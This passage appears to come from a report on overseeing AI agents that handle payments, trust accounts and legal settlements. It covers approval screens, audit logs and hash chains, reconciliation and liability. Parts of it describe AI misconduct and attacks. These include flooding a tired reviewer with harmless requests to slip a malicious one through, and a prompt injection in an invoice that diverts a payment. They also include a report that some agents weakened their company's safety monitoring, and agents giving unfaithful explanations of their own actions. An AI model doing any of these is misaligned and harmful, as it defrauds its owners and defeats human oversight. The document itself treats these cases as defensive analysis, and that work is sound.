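One remedy for reviewer fatigue is to send people fewer requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then catches two percentage points fewer with each review until the rate reaches 20%. When the software sent the reviewer every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. The best setting sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of dangerous actions through. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and the advantage follows from its assumption that reviewers tire in this way.

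Under the same assumptions, suppose 100 payments arrive at a payment office in random order, each is equally likely to be wrong, and the 25 largest contain 80% of the money. A manager who reviews all 100 protects about 56% of the money on average, while one who reviews only the largest 25 protects 80%. If the payments can wait until the afternoon, the manager could protect even more by sorting them by size, starting with the largest, and continuing past the 25th.

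An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a malicious request among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software escalated most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated about a quarter of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker sent roughly 100 harmless ones. Limiting how many requests an agent can submit would protect the reviewer similarly.

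But fewer approval requests do not necessarily make people more careful. In another part of Yan's experiment, participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but the agent completed more unrequested actions than when people decided every case. Participants had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. A company would do better to block actions outright where it can, such as payments to accounts outside the supplier file, and send a manager only the cases that need judgement.

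The manager also needs options besides approving or rejecting a payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system that can hand control to a person, who changes the details or adds information before any action runs. A manager who knows that half the roof repair is unfinished could reduce the $8,400 payment to $4,200 without rejecting the invoice.

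### What the approver sees

Hossain and colleagues also tested how the approval screen affects decisions. They divided 80 people among four versions of it, and each person judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| Information on the screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
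| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Showing the effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference from the full log could be due to chance. The two fullest screens were equally helpful when the harm depended on several linked steps. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a manager who sees one bad invoice in a thousand.

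For the repair invoice, a useful approval screen would show that $8,400 will leave the company's account today, which account will receive it, and whether the company has paid that account before. Ordinary software should take these facts from the supplier file and the payment request, because planted text can distort the agent's summary. At Citibank, a message that $894 million was about to leave the bank would have been much harder to overlook than a general warning about funds.

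Li and colleagues found that extra security warnings can backfire, often increasing people's trust in the agent. They recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to verify. For example, the screen could show the original invoice beside the payment form and require the manager to look at the account number before the approval button works.

### Independent sources and planted errors

A second reviewer is most useful when they use a different source of information from the first. One reviewer could compare the payment with the invoice, while the other asks the site manager whether the repair took place. If both rely on the agent's summary, a mistake in it can mislead them both.

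*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. To avoid this, the second reviewer could read the invoice and type in the amount and account number before the software reveals the agent's figures. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for large payments and changed bank details.

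A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting test errors among the real requests. The payment software must be able to recognise a test and block it even after approval, but the reviewer must not be able to tell it from a real request. Staff should know that such tests happen, though not when. If a manager catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With the earlier figures, that range would put the approval threshold between about $27,000 and $44,000.

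Planted errors also give reviewers something to find. A manager who checks 20 payments a day, with an error rate of 0.1%, sees a real mistake only about once every 50 working days. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that an obvious failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results support frequent tests over an annual exercise.

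The tests reveal only the kinds of error someone thinks to plant, so they should include unusual transactions as well as wrong amounts. If Citibank had run a mock loan repayment with only one of the three fields changed, all three reviewers would probably have approved it, and the bank could have corrected their misunderstanding before it sent any money.

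## Audit trails, reconciliation and correction

Some wrong payments will get past both the policy check and the finance manager. The company then has to work out what happened, recover what it can and, if a supplier or a court asks, prove its account of events. Nobody knows beforehand which payment will end in a dispute, so the software has to collect evidence for every payment.

### What the record contains

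Gong and colleagues divide this evidence into what exists before an action and what exists after it. A bank receipt proves that money moved, but not that anyone authorised the payment. An approval proves that somebody agreed, but not that the bank paid the right account. For the $8,400 repair invoice, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Stage | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Agent | AP-014, owned by the finance manager |
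| Before | Model | The exact version, and the version of the company's instructions to it |
| Before | Inputs | Copies of invoice 5513 and purchase order 908; version 41 of the supplier file |
| Before | Mandate | May pay matched repair invoices of up to $1,000 and propose larger ones |
| Before | Request | $8,400 to supplier 2207, account ending in 7730 |
| Before | Rule applied | Payment limit, version 6: "amount above limit", escalated |
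| Before | Approver | The finance manager, 5 October, with a copy of the approval screen |
| After | Bank confirmation | $8,400 paid on 6 October to the account ending in 7730 |
| After | Ledger entry | Number 20418, invoice 5513 marked as paid |
| After | Differences | None between the ledger and the bank |

For a motion, the docket number and the court's automatic notice would replace the bank confirmation and the ledger entry.

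All these entries need a shared reference number. At the lender that Guda and colleagues studied, the agents' tools kept logs that were good enough for fixing software faults, but an auditor who started from an applicant's case number could not reliably find the document searches and policy checks behind the decision. The firm then required every tool call to carry the case number, which meant changing and retesting every tool and took more work than including the number from the start would have.

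In Guda and colleagues' proposed design, the software also writes one log entry before a tool runs and another when it finishes, and numbers the entries for each case in order. A crash during a payment leaves a first entry without a second, and a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers.

### One disputed payment

Suppose the repair firm calls on 26 October to say it never received the $8,400. The bank confirmation shows the money went to an account ending in 7730, but the repair firm's account ends in 4471. The company might suspect the agent first, because the agent filled in the request.

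An accountant can use the record to test that suspicion. The request the finance manager approved already contained 7730. Its hash matches that of the request the payment software carried out, so nobody changed the number in between. Version 41 of the supplier file, which the policy check used, also contained 7730, and AP-014 has no permission to edit that file. The file's history shows that a clerk entered the new number on 1 October after receiving an email and that a colleague approved the change, but the field for a confirming phone call is empty.

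The agent and the policy check worked as designed. The mistake was in the change to the supplier file, so replacing the agent would not prevent the next fraud of this kind, but a rule that rejects new bank details unless there is a recorded phone call might.

If the log had recorded only the supplier's number, and not the version number of the supplier file, the evidence would have disappeared as soon as someone corrected the file. An auditor in November would have found 4471 in the file and 7730 on the bank statement, and would probably have blamed the agent for paying an account that was not on file.

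### The agent's explanation and the decision log

The accountant could also ask the agent why it chose that account, and it might answer that it had checked the bank details with the supplier. The model generates this answer too, and it may not describe what led to the request. To find out why the payment went ahead, the accountant should rely on the policy check's log. That log comes from fixed rules, so anyone with the same inputs can reproduce it.

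The decision log shows only why the software allowed or stopped a payment, not why the agent put one invoice ahead of another. The law sometimes requires the substantive reasons for a decision too, such as when a US lender refuses credit. Guda and colleagues found that logging each model's work separately was not enough to provide these reasons, because one agent fetched documents, another interpreted them and a third assembled the recommendation. The lender also had to record what the agents passed to one another.

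### Append-only storage, hash chains and replay

A log is weak evidence if the people or software it describes can edit it. Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. An administrator may still be able to switch that protection off, so a careful company also makes tampering visible by chaining the entries together:

**hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)**

Here *H* is the hash function, and the hash *hᵢ* of each entry depends on that entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the approver's name in entry 40, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 41. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later hash.

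Someone with full control of the log could rewrite the chain or delete the last few entries. The company can guard against both by sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as its accountant, every evening. A rewritten chain will not produce the hash the accountant already holds. Entries made since the last hash was sent remain exposed, so a company that moves large sums might send the hash every few minutes.

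The agent should have no control over the log of its actions. The policy check and the payment software should write the entries, and the agent's login should not allow it to edit or delete them, pause recording or change how long the company keeps them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The same restriction should apply to whoever runs the agent, because an administrator who controlled both the agent and the log could hide the agent's mistakes or their own.

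With a complete record, an auditor can replay a decision by feeding the stored request, supplier file, running totals and rules back into the policy check. If the result differs from the original, either the record is incomplete or the software did not follow its rules. The company could also use replay to test a new rule, for example by running last month's 1,000 payments against a lower limit and counting how many more would have needed approval.

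The log has to keep the model's actual output as well as its inputs, because replaying the model later is less reliable. The model may give a different answer to the same question, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version.

### Samples and full reconciliation

Managers and auditors often check a random sample of entries. When errors are rare, a small sample usually finds none. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 entries in a large ledger are wrong. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains no errors is:

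**(1 − 0.005)⁶⁰ ≈ 74%**

The auditor would need a sample of 598 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A clean sample of 60 rules out only error rates above about 5%, by the same reasoning as for clean trials before an agent is admitted.

Sampling also leaves most errors uncorrected. A company that makes 12,000 payments a year at this error rate will make 60 wrong ones, and even the sample of 598 would contain only about three of them. Sampling can estimate how often errors occur, but the suppliers and employees affected by the other 57 need someone to find their particular payments.

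Software can compare every payment with the bank's records instead. The differences it finds point to different problems:

| Difference | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The bank made a payment that has no approved request. | Somebody went around the policy check. |
| An approved request has no bank payment. | The bank rejected the payment or is still processing it. |
| The amounts or accounts do not match. | Somebody changed the payment after approval. |
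| The bank paid twice on one request. | The software sent the instruction again. |

The first row shows why the company needs an outside record. Gong and colleagues note that a log can cover every request the policy check received and still omit payments that bypassed it. The bank statement also has to come directly from the bank, because an agent that downloads the statement and passes it to the reconciliation software controls one side of the comparison.

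Full reconciliation would not have caught the payment to the account ending in 7730, because the ledger matched the bank's record of it. But the repair firm's monthly statement would have listed invoice 5513 as unpaid. Checking the ledger against large suppliers' statements is therefore also worthwhile, just as lawyers must compare a trust account with each client's balance.

Samples are still useful where there is no outside record to reconcile against. For example, a manager can check roof repairs by visiting five of the 60 buildings the company paid to repair last year.

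### FINRA and company auditors

FINRA (2025) suggests that brokerage firms using generative AI monitor its prompts and outputs continuously. This may include storing both, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors or bias. Version records are especially useful when errors follow an update. If wrong payments begin on 1 October and the records show that the vendor replaced the model that morning, the firm can check the new model first.

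FINRA warns that AI agents' complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions and how to monitor its access to systems and data. Its list of effective practices for technology in general includes keeping logs from a broad set of sources and reviewing the access of both human and non-human accounts. FINRA lists guardrails for agents only among possible considerations, so Guda and colleagues overstate its report when they describe them as a "required supervisory consideration" under it.

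The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires public companies in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors test those controls at many of these companies. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) of the accounting firm PwC argue that agents undermine the usual way of testing. An auditor can test ordinary software occasionally because it follows the same rules each time, but an agent may act differently when its inputs or context change. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend continuous monitoring and broader samples.

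One article describes a technology company whose agents worked in four separate business systems. When a salesperson closed a deal, one agent recorded the revenue, another bought outside services to fulfil the contract and a third raised the salesperson's commission. Every agent stayed within its permissions. In 87 cases the commission exceeded what the company earned on the deal after paying for those services, and nobody noticed for nine months. The article does not name the company, so the example is better read as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

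Acciarri and Sullivan propose that auditors pick a random transaction an agent carried out and ask the company to reconstruct it across every system, from first request to final ledger entry. They also ask whether companies include the software that coordinates their agents in their Sarbanes-Oxley assessment. PwC sells this kind of work, but the reconstruction test costs little, and a company is unlikely to pass it by chance. Occasional testing is still reasonable for a policy check with fixed rules, provided the auditor retests it whenever someone changes those rules. But the agent's own choices need the broader monitoring.

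### The Post Office Horizon cases

A detailed record can also do great harm if it is wrong and the law presumes it is right. The UK Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon in local branches run by sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster and prosecuted.

Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use evidence from it. Law Gazette reports that Parliament repealed this requirement and a common law presumption took its place. The 2025 government call for evidence *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* describes this as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued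 for the change and then no longer had to prove in court that its Horizon system was reliable.

Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Defendants could blame the computer system, Horizon, but the Post Office controlled it and the evidence they needed was inside it. In July 2025, a public inquiry concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised Horizon had faults, yet kept insisting in prosecutions that its figures were never wrong (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). A year later, the inquiry's chair was still working on the rest of the final report (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

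Parliament quashed the convictions by an Act in May 2024 but has left the presumption in place. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing it with a requirement that courts be satisfied that challenged computer evidence was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after Lord Arbuthnot reported that the minister preferred to act through court rules. According to the minister's comparison with other countries, which Arbuthnot cited, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of the system, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot added that criminal courts in those countries continue to function.

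The opposing worry is that requiring proof that the computer worked would affect almost every prosecution, because nearly all now include some computer output, such as a phone record or a card payment. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring this proof in every case. The committee approved draft amendments on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue, but did not include them in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which it made on 29 June.

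A middle course would vary the burden of proof by type of system. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that responded to the government's call for evidence, proposes three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Under this scheme, an AI agent's record of its own reasoning would presumably face the closest scrutiny, and a bank's confirmation of a transfer much less. US federal courts have not settled the question either. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held back a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

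The Horizon cases are relevant because companies will use agents' records in disputes with outsiders, although Horizon was not an AI agent and its failures don't show how often agents make mistakes. A hash chain can prove that nobody altered a shortfall after the software recorded it, but the shortfall may already have been false. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that their own design has the same limit, because a perfectly reconstructable record can still contain a wrong decision.

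During the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it, as Parallel Parliament records. A company that relies on its log in a dispute with a supplier should therefore give the supplier the disputed entry, the system's known faults, the dates of its updates, and a list of who could change the record.

### Correcting a wrong entry

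Once the company knows that the $8,400 went to the wrong account, its first job is to stop further payments there by blocking the account number and canceling any approved requests that the bank has not yet carried out. Suspending the agent may not be enough, because a token issued before the suspension could still work. The design by Gong and colleagues treats governing these outstanding tokens as a separate task.

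The company next asks its bank to recall the money. If the company owes the repair firm a second payment, that payment needs the same checks as the first. If corrections skipped approval, a thief could report a false mistake and ask for a refund to a new account.

Accountants correct a ledger by adding entries. Here the bank recovers part of the money:

| Date | New entry | Owed to the repair firm | Still to recover |
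|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Invoice 5513 paid | $0 | $0 |
| 26 October | Correction to entry 20418: wrong account paid | $8,400 | $8,400 |
| 28 October | Invoice 5513 paid to the account ending in 4471 | $0 | $8,400 |
| 12 November | Bank returns $5,100 | $0 | $3,300 |

The remaining $3,300 needs an owner, a deadline for senior review, and a named person who can decide to write it off. Otherwise it may stay in the books for years while everyone ignores it.

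If the company had deleted the entry of 6 October instead, the ledger would no longer match the bank statement, and a later auditor could not tell a corrected mistake from a concealed theft. But keeping an old entry can harm the person it describes. If a housing office wrongly lists a tenant as owing rent, the tenant may lose a flat because a landlord sees the crossed-out entry. To avoid this, the office can show outsiders only the corrected version and keep the history for auditors and the tenant.

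Everyone who relied on the wrong entry, including those who copied it, needs to hear about the correction, and a good log makes them easier to find. The lender's agents applied an outdated policy because staff had not yet approved the new version for agent use. For each case, the lender now records which policy document and version the agents retrieved, and when, so staff could list every affected applicant if this happened again. Guda and colleagues suggest going further and sending cases to a person as soon as a newer policy is waiting for approval.

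Correcting errors late costs far more, and money cannot undo the 20 years that someone lived with a conviction. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, a response to the inquiry's first volume, reports that more than £1.2 billion had gone to 9,100 people.

### Cost and confidentiality

Guda and colleagues calculate that with a case number on every log entry, the work of reconstructing a case depends on the number of steps in that case, not on the size of the whole log. Storing the log usually costs less than the staff time spent investigating discrepancies. If software compares 12,000 payments a year with the bank's records and flags 1% of them, staff have to investigate 120 differences a year, or two or three a week.

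A harder problem is that a full record of an agent's inputs may include medical bills, bank details or a lawyer's private advice to a client. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it in one place, and an opponent in a lawsuit may demand to see it. The lender reduced this risk by removing or replacing personal details before any text reached the model, and it kept the key to the replacements inside its own systems. But the model saw only selected fields, so human reviewers had to handle unusual cases.

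A law firm could put only a hash and a reference number in the main log and keep the document in the client's file, where fewer people can open it. If the firm later deletes the document, the chain of hashes stays intact, but nobody can replay the decision. The firm has to decide how long to keep the originals. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but a dispute over a payment or a filing can easily begin after that.

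An agent that only drafts letters rarely justifies this effort. The firm can keep each document's ordinary version history, and the lawyer who signs the letter can answer for its contents.

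## Payments, trust accounts and legal settlements

In the disputed repair payment, the bank recovered $5,100 of the $8,400 that went to the wrong account. With another payment method, the company might have recovered all of it or none. An agent's limits should therefore cover the payment method as well as the amount.

### Payments that the sender can take back

| Method | After a mistake |
|---|---|
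| Cheque | The payer can stop it until the bank has paid it. |
| Credit or debit card | The cardholder can dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card, often for months. |
| US ACH transfer, the usual method for payroll | The sender can reverse certain errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount, within five banking days. This works only if the money is still in the account. |
| Wire transfer | The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but once the recipient's bank has accepted it, the recipient usually has to agree. |
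| Instant bank payment | The payment is final within seconds, and the sender can only ask for its return. |
| Cryptocurrency | Nobody can normally reverse the transfer, though an exchange may freeze the money if it arrives there. |

The Law Society of Manitoba's *Electronic Funds Transfer Guideline* (2025) warns the Canadian province's lawyers that they may be unable to reverse an electronic transfer. If a firm uses only wires, its bank must block every other kind of electronic transfer from the account. A company could restrict an AI agent in the same way, for example to ACH transfers. It could also set a lower approval limit for instant payments, because it would recover less after a mistake. Reversible methods don't suit every purchase, since some sellers won't release goods until they have a payment the buyer can't reverse.

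### Recording what the user authorised

A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, to fill that gap. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers the payment.

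Suppose a café owner wants a dehumidifier for up to $400 and is present for the purchase. The agent finds one for $379, and the shop sends a signed description of the order. The agent passes this to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model. The owner reads the order there and signs both mandates. A hash ties the mandates to that order, so if the price later rises to $479, the shop has to reject the purchase.

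If the owner will be away, they sign a set of conditions in advance. The agent later chooses a product and signs the final mandates itself.

| | Owner present | Owner absent |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approves | One dehumidifier at $379 from one shop | Any dehumidifier of up to $400, until Friday |
| The final signature comes from | The owner | The agent, using a key named in the owner's conditions |
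| The shop and the payment provider check | The owner's signature and the order | Both signatures, and the order against the owner's conditions |

The protocol's designers treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so ordinary software has to carry out every check. They also forbid the agent to reuse the same advance conditions for a second order unless the first was rejected. A manipulated agent may ignore that rule, so a careful payment provider would keep its own list of the conditions each agent has used.

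Card networks are building similar systems. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by lawyers at Freshfields, describes schemes that give the agent a single-purpose token instead of the card number and let the customer limit the agent's spending. Mastercard developed the Verifiable Intent framework with Google. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys, took over work on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent in May 2026, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*. Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026).

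These records have rarely been tested in real disputes. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in agent commerce, described AP2 in early 2026 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation.

If everyone follows the protocol, the mandates can prove that the owner signed certain conditions and that the purchase met them, but not that the conditions matched what the owner wanted. The agent writes the conditions after interpreting the request, and the specification does not cover that interpretation. If the owner needed a machine for a large cellar and the agent wrote only "dehumidifier, up to $400", a travel-sized one at $399 would pass every check. The specification also leaves open how long companies must keep the records, how they retrieve them and how they resolve a dispute.

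### Who bears the loss

If the agent spends $479 despite the $400 limit, the mandates show that the shop or the payment provider should have refused the payment. The specification assigns responsibility for the checks but not for the loss, so contracts, card rules and payment law determine who bears it.

A payment that meets the recorded conditions is harder to dispute. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a UK security think tank, gives the example of a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A prompt injection in one invoice makes the agent pay a fraudster. UK law offers two routes to a refund:

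- **Unauthorised payments.** Banks must refund payments to which the customer did not consent. Customers can consent in advance, so the bank may argue that the business did so when it set up the agent. The business may reply that it agreed to pay suppliers, not to follow a fraudster's instructions.
- **Authorised fraud.** Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending money. The rules cover consumers, charities and very small businesses, but define the fraud as an attempt to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer". Here the fraudster deceived only software.

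Freshfields suggests regulators might extend the second route to agents by analogy. The sending and receiving banks would then split the refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Banks would have a strong reason to detect such fraud, but they would also pay for weaknesses in agents they did not build or choose.

In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, announced plans for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). It published its expectations in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, borrow or invest, and that firms have to work out which of these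 activities need authorisation. Eight days after the FCA's publication, RUSI still placed agents' payments in a "regulatory grey area".

EU law also depends on consent. Both EU and UK rules require strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a phone. Freshfields finds that none of these rules explicitly covers authentication by anything other than a human. One solution is a short-lived token showing that the customer has already passed the check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the recipient's name matches the account before a transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. If an agent ignores this warning, its owner could bear the loss, so the agent should send every mismatch to a person.

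In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on new payment rules that would entitle customers to a refund if they were deceived by someone posing as their bank. This provision would not cover an AI agent's payment of a false supplier invoice.

In the United States, liability for a payment made by an AI agent depends on the payment method. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* points out that the rules were all written for human payers. Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised debit-card payments and bank transfers. But if a consumer gives someone a card or password and that person spends too much, the consumer is liable under the official commentary until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Regulators had relatives and co-workers in mind, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning covers software. For credit cards,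 liability depends on whether the person using the card had real or apparent authority and whether the cardholder benefited.

Regulation E does not protect businesses. A bank can usually leave the loss from a business wire with the customer if it followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. A company whose agent sends a wrong payment with a valid login should therefore expect to bear the loss.

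At the banking conference, an enforcement lawyer from New York argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. This would give providers, who are in the best position to improve the agent, a reason to improve it. The approach works less well when the customer's instructions were vague or a shop skipped its checks.

Until the law is clearer, a customer can limit losses with a prepaid wallet, one of the models Freshfields describes. If the café owner puts $400 in it, the agent cannot spend more than that, whoever is liable. The owner also doesn't have to give the agent a bank password, a practice MAS advises against.

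### Client money in a trust account

A law firm may hold money for dozens of clients in one trust account. The bank sees a single balance, but each client owns a separate part of it. The Law Society of Ontario's *Bookkeeping Guide* (2022) tells lawyers to deposit client money by the end of the next banking day and keep their own money elsewhere. They may withdraw client money only for a few purposes, such as a payment the client requires or fees the firm has already billed.

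Using one client's money for another is misconduct even if the firm puts it back. The first client agreed to let the firm hold the money for a particular purpose, not to lend it out, and bears the risk of loss until it is returned. New Jersey's Supreme Court, in *In re Wilson* (1979), counted unauthorised temporary use as misappropriation whether or not the lawyer gains from it.

A lawyer whose agent made the transfer without their knowledge would probably face a lighter penalty, but would still have to replace the money and explain the lack of supervision. Ontario lawyers remain responsible for their trust records no matter who keeps them.

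Lawyers check a trust account with a *three-way reconciliation*, which compares the bank statement, the firm's record of all trust transactions and the balances of individual clients. The Law Society of Ontario's *Financial management* (2013) requires a monthly comparison, with a list of what the firm holds for each client and reasons for any difference. Suppose an agent pays a $5,000 appraisal fee for an estate that has only $3,000 in the account. At the end of the month, the records might look like this:

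| Record | Calculation | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | $65,000, less a $2,000 cheque that nobody has cashed yet | $63,000 |
| Firm's trust journal | All receipts less all payments | $63,000 |
| Client balances | Injured cyclist $40,000 + house buyer $25,000 + estate −$2,000 | $63,000 |

The three totals match, but the firm has spent $2,000 that belongs to the cyclist or the house buyer. Only the estate's negative balance shows this. If the estate pays in $2,000 before the end of the month, the negative balance disappears, and a monthly check of closing balances alone will miss the misuse.

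The policy check should therefore look at the client's own balance before each payment. The Law Society of Alberta requires lawyers to confirm that both the client's ledger and the bank account can cover a withdrawal. The software must also exclude deposits that have not cleared. If a client's cheque bounces after the firm has spent the money, the bank takes the amount back from the shared account, and other clients' money covers the shortfall.

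### Rules that require two people

Several Canadian regulators already require two people for an electronic transfer from a trust account:

| Province | Enters the transfer | Authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | One person, with a password | Another person, with a separate password |
| British Columbia | Someone other than the authorising lawyer | The lawyer |
| Manitoba | A lawyer or a member of support staff | A practising lawyer |

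In Ontario, section 12 of the law society's By-Law 9 governs electronic transfers of trust funds. Before a transfer, someone with signing authority, normally a lawyer or other licensee, completes and signs a form with the details. The firm compares the form with the bank's confirmation by the end of the second banking day after the transfer. A sole practitioner without employees may enter and authorise the transfer alone, and the Law Society of British Columbia's *Electronic Transfer of Trust Funds* makes a similar exception.

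An agent could not authorise a transfer in British Columbia or Manitoba, where the authoriser must be a lawyer, and it would not satisfy Ontario's requirement for "another person". It is less certain whether an agent could enter the transfer details. A clerk who checks and submits a form filled in by software has arguably still entered the transfer. But an agent that logs in and submits the form alone is not a person, and British Columbia's form asks for the name and position of the person who entered the details.

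Manitoba's guideline is even stricter. Staff may not share bank logins with third-party software for any reason, even to download transactions into an accounting program. An agent could still work from a statement that a clerk has downloaded, or fill in a transfer request. But the Law Society of Manitoba's sample form, *Electronic Funds Transfer of Trust Money* (2025), requires signatures from the people who prepare, authorise and start the transfer. The safest reading of these rules is that an agent may draft the request but should have no login that can submit or approve it.

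Dye & Durham's *eChequeOut Instructions*, a help page for legal accounting software, explains that a transfer in British Columbia must be started and authorised from different logins, but one person can use both. That suits a sole practitioner who qualifies for the exception. In a larger firm, a lawyer could get around the rule by using an agent's login as one of the two.

US rules vary by state. New York, for example, allows only lawyers admitted there to sign for a trust account. In a January 2026 ethics opinion, the State Bar of Michigan allowed lawyers to accept payments through apps such as Venmo but told them to move client money promptly to a trust account (*SBM issues ethics opinion on the use of person-to-person payment applications*, 2026). The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) covers generative AI in general. Neither opinion settles whether an agent may move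 trust money, so firms have to apply the trust-account rules themselves.

### The client's decision to settle

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2, which most states follow closely, the client decides whether to settle a civil case. An agent can help with a legal settlement without taking that decision, provided the firm separates four jobs:

| Job | What the agent may do | Who decides |
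|---|---|---|
| Calculate | Add up losses and work out what the client would receive | The lawyer checks the figures |
| Propose | Draft an offer | The client approves it and the lawyer sends it |
| Accept | Draft the acceptance | The client decides and the lawyer sends it |
| Pay out | Prepare the payment requests | The lawyer authorises each payment |

An agent needs the client's approval before sending a settlement proposal because the other side can accept it. If the agent offers to settle for $35,000 and the insurer agrees an hour later, the client may have lost the chance to ask for more.

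### When an agent's message is binding

Software can form a contract under US law. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), under which "electronic agents" can reach an agreement even if no person reviewed its terms. The parties must have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from their conduct. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires the software's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

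If an AI agent emails an acceptance from a lawyer's account, the email could meet these conditions. The client can object that nobody had authority to settle, and in most states hiring a lawyer does not give the lawyer that authority. Some courts still enforce the agreement if the client led the other side to believe that the lawyer had it. The client may then bring a claim against the firm.

Insurers run the same risk. In *Forcelli v. Gelco Corp.* (2013), a New York appeals court held an injury defendant to a $230,000 settlement because the insurer's claims adjuster had confirmed it by email. An AI agent with access to the adjuster's account could send the same message.

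The owner of software can be bound by a transaction the software makes by mistake. UETA protects some individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's software, but leaves most other errors to the ordinary law of mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's highest court upheld the trades. The judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. A court may reason differently about a model that chooses its own terms, because the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules.

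A firm can reduce this risk by telling the other side at the start that no settlement binds the client until the client signs a written agreement. It should also keep the agent from sending messages itself, as National Law Review recommends.

### An injury claim from offer to payment

Suppose a delivery van injures a cyclist, whose law firm charges 30% of any settlement. The van's insurer first offers $32,000 and later raises its offer to $40,000. The agent can quickly calculate what each offer is worth to the client:

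| | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $32,000 | $40,000 |
| Firm's fee | −$9,600 | −$12,000 |
| Case expenses | −$1,600 | −$1,600 |
| Hospital's claim for treatment | −$6,400 | −$6,400 |
| **Client receives** | **$14,400** | **$20,000** |

The whole claim might then proceed as follows, in a firm that uses two people for every trust transfer:

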